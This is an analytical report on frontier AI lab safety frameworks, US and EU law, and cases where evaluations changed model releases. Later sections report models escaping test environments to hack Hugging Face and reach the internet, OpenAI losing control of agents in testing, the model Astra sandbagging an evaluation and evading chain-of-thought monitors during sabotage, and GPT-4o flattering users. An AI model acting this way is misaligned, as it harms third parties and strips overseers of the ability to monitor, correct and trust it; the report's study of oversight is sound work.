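According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the company release a model only if its risk, with safeguards counted, was "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision kept two levels, High and Critical, which apply to a model's capabilities. According to The Decoder, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The Critical level comes closest to a promise to stop, because OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also controls when the halt ends.

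OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, stronger protections or a delay, and AiNews reports that OpenAI expects its leadership to act on the group's guidance. The leadership can still accept the remaining risk, and the board can reverse that decision. Rejecting a recommendation would be an override in the sense used here. It would be easier to identify than an override at Anthropic, where the same people judge the assessment and decide how to respond.

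In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because, as Constantin reports, most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The existing version stayed in use in the meantime. On 1 September OpenAI classified its model Astra as Critical for cyberattacks under the framework and said the classification required stronger safeguards.

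OpenAI introduced some new rules before the new framework. It now requires close monitoring of all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost.

This rule resembles the output floor in banking. Constantin's account of an earlier failure suggests why OpenAI wanted it. During testing, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. When a safeguard depends on a lab's own estimate of danger, a lab that underestimates the danger also loses the safeguard.

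On 28 September, OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It published early guidelines on what the documents should contain and was still working on a framework to formalise them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. If OpenAI applies these reviews as described, an unfavourable evaluation could stop a model well before its launch.

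### When a competitor's behaviour changes the rule

Both companies let their obligations depend on what other labs do, but from opposite starting points. Anthropic must delay development and deployment of a highly capable model in two situations:

- **It has a clear lead.** If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
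- **All its close competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic must wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match it, but need not delay.

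Suppose Anthropic and two other labs are all about to complete highly capable models, and one of the others has weak safeguards. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Commercial pressure to continue would also be strongest in this situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments do not cover, which leaves the decision to its judgement.

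OpenAI's clause, by contrast, keeps its safeguards in force unless another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI may then lower its requirements only if it has rigorously confirmed what happened, judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

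The difference matters most when a lab knows little about its competitors, which Anthropic expects to happen often. Without good evidence about them, OpenAI has no grounds to lower its safeguards, but Anthropic has no duty to delay, because its commitments require evidence before that duty begins. OpenAI's clause is closer to the logic of a safety case because it requires evidence for relaxing a protection.

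### One document for the lab and another for the law

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets California's AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under its main rule, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is higher than acceptable unless further measures reduce that risk sufficiently. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve further development, internal use and release. It must record why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion.

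The consequence is clear, but "acceptable" has no fixed meaning. The framework describes three tiers of ability for each of several kinds of risk, and it does not classify any tier as too dangerous to release. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a new tier. If a model reaches such a score, OpenAI investigates further, for instance with expert testers, and then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". If Harrier were an OpenAI model, nine break-ins against a preset score of five would start that investigation, but OpenAI could still conclude that Harrier had not reached the tier. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold as a precaution, because it could not rule this out.

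Anthropic, too, keeps its legal commitments separate from its own policy. It says the Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some legal requirements but is not meant to cover them all, because it wants the policy to focus on its most important measures. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense of threats to human existence or global stability. Where a law such as California's defines the term with specific numbers, Anthropic addresses that definition in a separate compliance framework.

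OpenAI gives similar reasons for keeping its two frameworks separate. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and says the governance framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The separation lets the company use its own definitions and change its practice without waiting for legislators. The Preparedness Framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the governance framework also covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

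The use test rules out a rating system built only for the regulator, but it allows a bank to keep separate estimates for its own use if it can explain the differences and show a clear link. OpenAI can show some links between its legal document and its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. The highest cyber tier in the legal document uses the same description as the framework's Critical level, the Safety Advisory Group advises under both, and the legal document refers readers to the framework for details of how the company makes deployment decisions. But OpenAI does not explain the differences one by one, as a bank would have to.

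Manipulation is the clearest example of a risk that OpenAI treats differently in the two documents. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation as a critical risk. A year later OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its governance framework, because the EU's code requires developers to assess it. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release will often address it better than testing before release. While OpenAI takes this approach, a test for manipulation is unlikely to govern a release.

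OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, is stricter about training than the governance framework, because a Critical result can halt development. The governance framework makes acceptable risk a condition for approving further development, but it expressly forbids only deployment when the risk is too high. It covers internal use in only some cases, and then only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A regulator relying on the governance framework alone could cite a clear rule against a release but a much weaker one against a training run.

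The German supervisor could not see the interest rates that suggested there was a second set of numbers. OpenAI publishes both its documents, so outsiders can find the differences between them, but they cannot see which one the staff consult when a test goes badly.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, required the company to write a safety case when a model reached a "critical capability level". The company could make the model generally available only after a governance body had found the case adequate. The same version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reached the levels for AI research, which made it more specific about internal use than OpenAI's legal framework. The *Frontier Safety Framework* was less definite about stopping. Its February 2025 version said that the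 response to inadequate safeguards might include a halt to deployment or development, and warned that the company's adherence could depend on whether other labs adopted similar measures.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, set firmer consequences. Meta would stop developing a model with critical risk, and would not release one with high risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. But a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta listed. If a competitor's model could already do the same, Meta could argue that its own did not qualify. OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards because of a competitor, whereas Meta could get a similar result from how it defined the threshold.

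xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, relied on numbers. To deploy a model, xAI required it to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Nobody can reinterpret a score of one in ten as a pass. But a precise limit can still be lenient. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. xAI also chose the questions, and it could replace them.

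### The rules compared

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI refer to their 2025 frameworks.

| Trigger | Required consequence | Decision-maker | Room for discretion | Covers training or internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three to six months since the last risk report | Publish a new report that weighs risks against benefits | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No maximum level of risk | Internal models, if the company finds significantly greater risk |
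| Anthropic: release of a significantly more capable model | Publish an analysis of its risks | Company management | What counts as "significantly" | No |
| Anthropic: finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk | Publish an analysis within 30 days | Company management | When to make the finding | Internal use |
| Anthropic: marginal risk plays a major part in going ahead | Obtain approval of the risk report | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | What counts as "major" | Both, if the decision concerns them |
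| Anthropic: highly capable model, and either a clear lead or only careful competitors | Delay until the risk argument is strong, or protection matches competitors' | Company management | Evidence about competitors | Both |
| OpenAI, own policy: High capability | Adequate safeguards before deployment | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Whether safeguards suffice; competitor clause | Mainly release |
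| OpenAI, own policy: Critical capability | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | OpenAI writes the standard; competitor clause | Both |
| OpenAI, legal framework: residual risk above the acceptable level | No deployment unless further measures reduce the risk | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | No fixed meaning of "acceptable" | Internal use in some cases; no express ban on training |
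| Google DeepMind: critical capability level | Safety case approved before general release | Corporate governance body | Whether the case is adequate | Large-scale internal use, for AI research levels |
| Meta: critical risk | Stop development | Senior managers | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the harm | Training |
| xAI: answers one in 20 restricted requests or more | No deployment | Company management | Choice of test questions | No |

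## What does the law require labs to do with their risk assessments?

Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a lab that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. Large developers now also risk a fine. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI in August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

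A law can require a lab to assess a model's risks, to consider the assessment in its decisions, and not to go ahead if the risk is too high. A lab that only has to consider an assessment can study a bad result and release the model anyway. California requires large labs to assess risks and consider the results, but it forbids a risky release only if the lab's own framework does. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must not go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable, but each company defines what is acceptable.

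### California enforces the rules that labs write

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including setting capability thresholds and choosing safeguards based on test results. One is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to "use it extensively internally".

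A lab can satisfy that wording with a weak review, since the approach it has to describe could be a meeting at which executives look through the test results. Hong Kong's banking supervisor wanted ratings to have a direct and observable influence on a bank's decisions, whereas SB 53 requires the review to be part of the decision but doesn't require it to affect the outcome.

The duty to comply with the framework can be much stricter, depending on what the lab wrote. The fictional model Harrier crossed its developer's threshold, so the developer's framework bars outsiders from using it until its safeguards pass a separate test. If SB 53 covers the developer, releasing Harrier before then would break the law. If the developer had promised only to take the results into account, it could legally release Harrier after reading them.

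A lab that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises. A lab can also change its promises. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days after making the change, so outsiders may learn of a looser rule only after the lab has released a model under it.

John Bailey defends this kind of law in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If a legislature had fixed the tests in 2025, some of them would probably now be too easy to distinguish between models. But legislators could have let labs choose their own tests and still required them to hold back a model that failed.

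The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which even the smallest company with these duties earns in less than a day. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly summary of amendments. A court might count several violations, and a lab would also suffer bad publicity, but the fine alone would not deter a lab that expected a delay to cost it tens of millions of dollars.

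Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the Attorney General first has to find out what happened inside the lab. Under SB 53, employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can tell the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law, and the company may not punish them for it. An employee who saw executives override a test result could report it this way. According to the Assembly's summary, legislators removed contractors from this protection, which could exclude some of the outside specialists that labs hire to test their models.

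SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a lab follows its framework. A lab might break this rule if it announced that it had based a release decision on its evaluations when executives had decided beforehand. It would have a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

### Before the release

A large lab that releases a new frontier model in California must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results no later than the day of release. It does not have to explain how the results affected its decision to release the model. A lab can therefore comply without showing whether it was prepared to cancel the release.

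SB 53 requires more of labs on internal use than they had generally promised. A lab must describe how it manages the catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public cannot see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests. A lab must also review the risks before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but the law does not define that word, so the lab decides how many of its staff can use a model before the review.

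The law's biggest gap is that it does not require a lab to review its assessments before starting or continuing a training run, even though it defines catastrophic risk to include risk from developing a model. A lab's own framework could fill this gap. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of a model with Critical capability, but it has a separate document for its legal duties. It is unclear whether a California court would enforce the promise.

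### The EU's rule on going ahead

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. The code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

Commitment 4 of the code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, sets out two steps. Under Measure 4.1, a company sets criteria for acceptable systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and determines whether its model meets them. Under Measure 4.2, it decides whether to proceed with the model's development, release or use "based on the systemic risk acceptance determination".

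Basing a decision on an assessment is a stricter requirement than reviewing the assessment as part of the decision. Commitment 5 adds that the company must use safeguards throughout the model's life to ensure the risks are acceptable. A company that found the risk unacceptable and carried on unchanged would break the code, so the evaluation governs the decision at any company that follows these commitments.

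Under the EU code, companies write their own criteria, so a company with lenient criteria could find almost any model acceptable. Banks' estimates of default had a similar weakness, but the Basel Committee fixed the formula that turned those estimates into capital requirements. The EU code lets companies choose both the evidence and the standard it has to meet.

A lab can use one document to comply with both laws, and METR (2025) drafted a sample framework that marks which passages derive from the EU code and which from SB 53. OpenAI's governance framework, written for both laws, rules out deploying a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. SB 53 requires a lab to comply with its own framework, so California could probably fine OpenAI for breaking a rule that the company adopted partly to satisfy the EU.

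The Commission has stronger powers than California's Attorney General has under SB 53. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from August 2026 it could demand information, get access to models and have them recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of $500 million, the maximum is $15 million, or 15 times California's maximum for a single violation.

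It is less certain that the Commission can apply these powers to training and internal use. The code covers "development", but the AI Act exempts research activities. A lab could argue that training or testing a model is research until it puts the model on the market.

### New York follows California

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as close to SB 53, with a few important differences. The law firm Davis Polk writes that large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. As in California, a strict framework would constrain a lab more than a vague one.

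New York's final RAISE Act requires labs to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, but it has lower fines than the original proposal and leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protection (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Without such audits and protection, the state will find it harder to learn whether a lab followed its framework when it made a decision. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which Bailey groups with New York's and California's as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

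| | California (SB 53) | EU (code of practice) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the lab assess the risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes, under its framework |
| Must it consider the assessment when deciding? | Yes, in the way its framework describes | Yes, and it must base the decision on its finding | Probably as in California |
| Must it hold back if the risk is too high? | Only if its framework contains such a rule | Yes, by its own criteria | Only if its framework contains such a rule |
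| Do these duties cover internal use? | Yes, if the use is extensive | Yes, but the Act exempts research | Probably as in California |
| Do they cover training? | Only if its framework does | Yes, but the Act exempts research | Depends on its framework |

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In this dispute, described earlier, the group thought that a high cyber risk was enough to require misalignment safeguards, while OpenAI said that the risk had to occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI also pointed out that it had explained its meaning in the model's safety report.

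OpenAI published that explanation with the model. Either it only clarified the framework and the company had complied all along, or it changed what the framework required and OpenAI had loosened a binding rule on the very day it needed the looser version. SB 53 lets a court settle such a question, which no independent body could do before. But only the Attorney General can bring a case, so The Midas Project could not bring one itself.

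The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 exposed a different limit. SB 53 requires labs to report "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An earlier draft defined some kinds of incident more broadly, but legislators narrowed them to cases of actual harm. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called this a mistake. In August OpenAI said that California's law should go further, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its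 competitors.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The state sued on 16 November, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws are much older than SB 53 and apply to any business. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that other laws forbid.

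Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If he proves that OpenAI had this evidence and carried on, the case will show a lab overriding its risk evidence during development, the stage SB 53 covers least. He is asking for an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI trains and tests its models. SB 53 itself provides only a fine for breaking a framework.

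Four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX four days earlier. They want a court to halt further development at all five companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the unfair competition law instead. A general freeze would stop training regardless of what a lab's evaluations had found.

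In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers questioned in October whether the AI Act covers such research. If the Commission opens an investigation, the case could show whether the code's commitment on development has any legal force despite the research exemption.

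### Proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

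The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator willing to refuse approval could then stop a release because of a bad evaluation result, even if the lab's executives wanted to go ahead. But the approval would come after training, and perhaps after months of internal use.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would intervene earlier by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and allowing the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could affect training directly. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, so a lab that ignored a warning might have to pay for the damage. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

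## When have evaluations changed what a lab released or trained?

Laws and policies leave release and training decisions mostly to the labs, so the best evidence of whether evaluations govern those decisions is how labs have responded to bad results. In at least three cases since May 2025, a result led a lab to strengthen a model's safeguards or restrict access to it, but the lab did not abandon the model in any of these three cases. OpenAI's broadest pauses in training, in the summer and autumn of 2026, followed incidents that its evaluations had not prevented.

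The public record is incomplete because a lab may not disclose bad test results, whether it then drops the model or releases it. The table lists the main cases that outsiders know enough about to judge.

| Case | Result, and when it came | What the lab did | Would it probably have done the same anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Before launch, some expert testers thought the model behaved oddly | Released it, then withdrew it within days when users complained | Yes, the testers' doubts did not stop the launch |
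| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Before launch, tests could not rule out serious help with biological weapons | Released it with stronger safeguards | It would have released the model, but probably without those safeguards |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Before general release, tests found a leap in hacking ability | Gave access only to selected organisations | Probably not, though a shortage of computing power may have contributed |
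| OpenAI: training pause after the Hugging Face attack, summer 2026 | No test result; a model had broken into another company's systems | Paused some training for two weeks | Yes, the pause did not depend on a score |
| OpenAI: Astra, August to September 2026 | During development, tests could not rule out a Critical cyber rating | Paused some internal work, added safeguards, then released it | Partly, because the attack had already led to tighter rules |
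| OpenAI: second training pause, September 2026 | During training, a model reached the internet, which the safety case had assumed was impossible | Paused work on its most capable models for 11 days | It would have stopped that run, but perhaps not the others |
| Anthropic: training delay, November 2026 | Before training, the company judged its security and alignment too weak for the next model | Postponed the run by at least six weeks | Unclear, because it has named no specific test |

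### Two models released on the same day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, the safeguards its policy required for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models but could not rule it out in Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had it. In one trial, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

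On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without ASL-3. In the same trial, Sonnet 4 raised scores by a factor of about 1.7. Comparing the two models gives a rare indication of what Anthropic would have done with a different score. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet was also the cheaper model, meant for heavier everyday use. Classifiers use computing power and block some harmless requests, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep them off Sonnet.

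In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for ASL-3 with four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers that check conversations as they happen, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. Anthropic had decided to build these protections long before it tested Opus 4, so the tests determined only when it would turn them on.

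Anthropic did not announce a delay to Opus 4, so the evaluation probably governed the safeguards but perhaps not the launch date. Launching on time is weak evidence that a lab ignored its tests, since a lab that builds safeguards early will rarely need to delay.

### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws, but not clearly better in practice at finding them.

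The main rival explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The two-month gap fits either explanation, since Anthropic might have been waiting for safeguards or for more computers. But Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which is a way of handling dangerous requests. A company short only of computing power would more likely have limited each customer's use or raised the price.

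Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so executives acted on the result at their own discretion. The case is good evidence that an evaluation changed a release, but it gives little reason to think the policy would ensure that the next evaluation does the same.

### Four weeks with Astra

OpenAI's framework did cover hacking, and it required safeguards during development as well as before release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it announced this the next day. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools). Axios' *OpenAI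 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating and pauses some work on Astra |
| 18 August | A significant number of research tasks are still on hold, including the largest planned training run |
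| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The formal rating came four days after the large run had restarted and two days before the launch, too late to change much. OpenAI had already acted on an earlier, more tentative finding, as soon as it could not exclude the worst case. If it had waited for certainty, it would have lost nearly four weeks of protection. But this order of events also meant that OpenAI never reported a complete halt to Astra's development. Its framework calls for one at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had decided that the safeguards were adequate before it formally assigned the rating.

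The attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to tell what the evaluation changed. The attack happened in July, did not involve Astra, and had already led OpenAI to tighten security throughout its research. Comparing Astra with Sol, OpenAI's previous model, helps separate the effects of the attack from those of the evaluation. After the attack, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August OpenAI extended monitoring to everything else Astra did with tools. It did not do the same for Sol, which it rated High instead of Critical. OpenAI was dealing with the same attack in the same month in both cases, so the difference in ratings is the most likely reason it treated the models differently.

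The result had commercial costs too. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release and at first offered its most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI had not published a launch date before August, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was, but the finding of 7 August held Astra back by at most 27 days.

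### What OpenAI found before it released Astra

Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too. Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected web browser and operating system, and it found ways through the defences of both.

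OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards could contain this ability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers and restrictions on high-risk users. In another test, OpenAI planted fake targets to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

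One of Astra's results was worse than Sol's. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can control this reasoning better than Sol could and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to hide, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

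This matters because monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on to release a model at the Critical level. OpenAI replied that Astra had evaded the monitors mainly when instructed to, and that it broke security rules less often than Sol overall. OpenAI considers a model's own good behaviour the first line of defence and monitoring the second. That argument is reasonable, but the evidence of good behaviour also comes from evaluations, and Astra was able to fake a poor score on one. OpenAI published the finding, promised to investigate and released the model. The overview gives no threshold at which weaker monitoring would have delayed the launch.

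In August, The Next Web had asked in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* whether OpenAI would keep to its framework under commercial pressure. OpenAI did so to the extent that it delayed work and added safeguards at real cost. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would have held Astra back for six months if the safeguards had failed, because OpenAI itself judged that they passed.

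### Launches that went ahead

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. A few days later the company explained that its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the update, but that it had no specific test for flattery. It said that releasing the update had been the wrong decision.

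The trial with users probably did govern the launch, since OpenAI would have been unlikely to release an update they disliked. OpenAI had measured how much users liked the model but had only the experts' impression of what was wrong with it, and it followed the measurement over the experts' judgement. It promised afterwards to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the evidence was a matter of judgement. Flattery was not among the severe risks in OpenAI's safety framework, so the case is better evidence of the company's habits under pressure than of whether it would follow that framework.

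In other launches that year, outsiders could not see the results in time to compare them with the decision:

- **Google** made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. It described the early version as experimental.
- **OpenAI** released its research tool, deep research, to paying customers at the start of February and published the safety report more than three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.
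- **xAI** released Grok 4 in July and published its safety document in August. An adviser to the company said at the time that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

All three companies may have tested their models on time, and their executives could have read the results before approving the launch, even though the documents came out late. But a lab that publishes after launch already knows how the public has received the model and can choose its wording to suit. Google's and OpenAI's explanations also depended on labels, "experimental" and "frontier", that the companies applied themselves. California's SB 53 has since addressed part of this problem by setting a release-day deadline for summaries.

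Reports of shortened testing bear more directly on whether results could have arrived in time to affect a release. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work faster.

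Automation can shorten a test once the testers know what to look for, but it helps less with finding abilities that nobody has thought of, the kind the GPT-4 tester described. So OpenAI could have run more tests in a week than it once ran in a month and still have been less likely to find an unexpected ability.

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests for the original GPT-4o into about a week, and that staff were invited to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The invitations suggest that executives expected a good score, much as the Nimrod's engineers expected to find the aircraft safe. They do not prove that OpenAI would have ignored a bad score, since it could have cancelled the party.

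### Why OpenAI paused its training

OpenAI's broadest interruptions to training began after something went wrong. A smaller case followed the same pattern before the Hugging Face attack became public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it internally, it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It then replayed some of the same situations with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions. The company judged those it missed to be minor.

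In this case, an observed failure changed the decision, and the evaluations changed afterwards. The new evaluations are still useful because the next model has to pass a test based on a real failure, but the original ones had not prevented staff from getting access to the model.

The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking ability. The models were meant to attack practice targets, but they got out of the test environment and compromised another company's systems. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was responding to the attack rather than to the evaluation's result. A high score on the practice targets would not have caused a pause, and the attack would have been alarming whatever the models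 scored.

OpenAI's August announcement gave both the attack and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down. Its more specific September account placed the two-week pause after the attack, as did *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The attack therefore explains that pause better than Astra's results do. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, it had stronger safeguards on customers' use of its models than on its own research.

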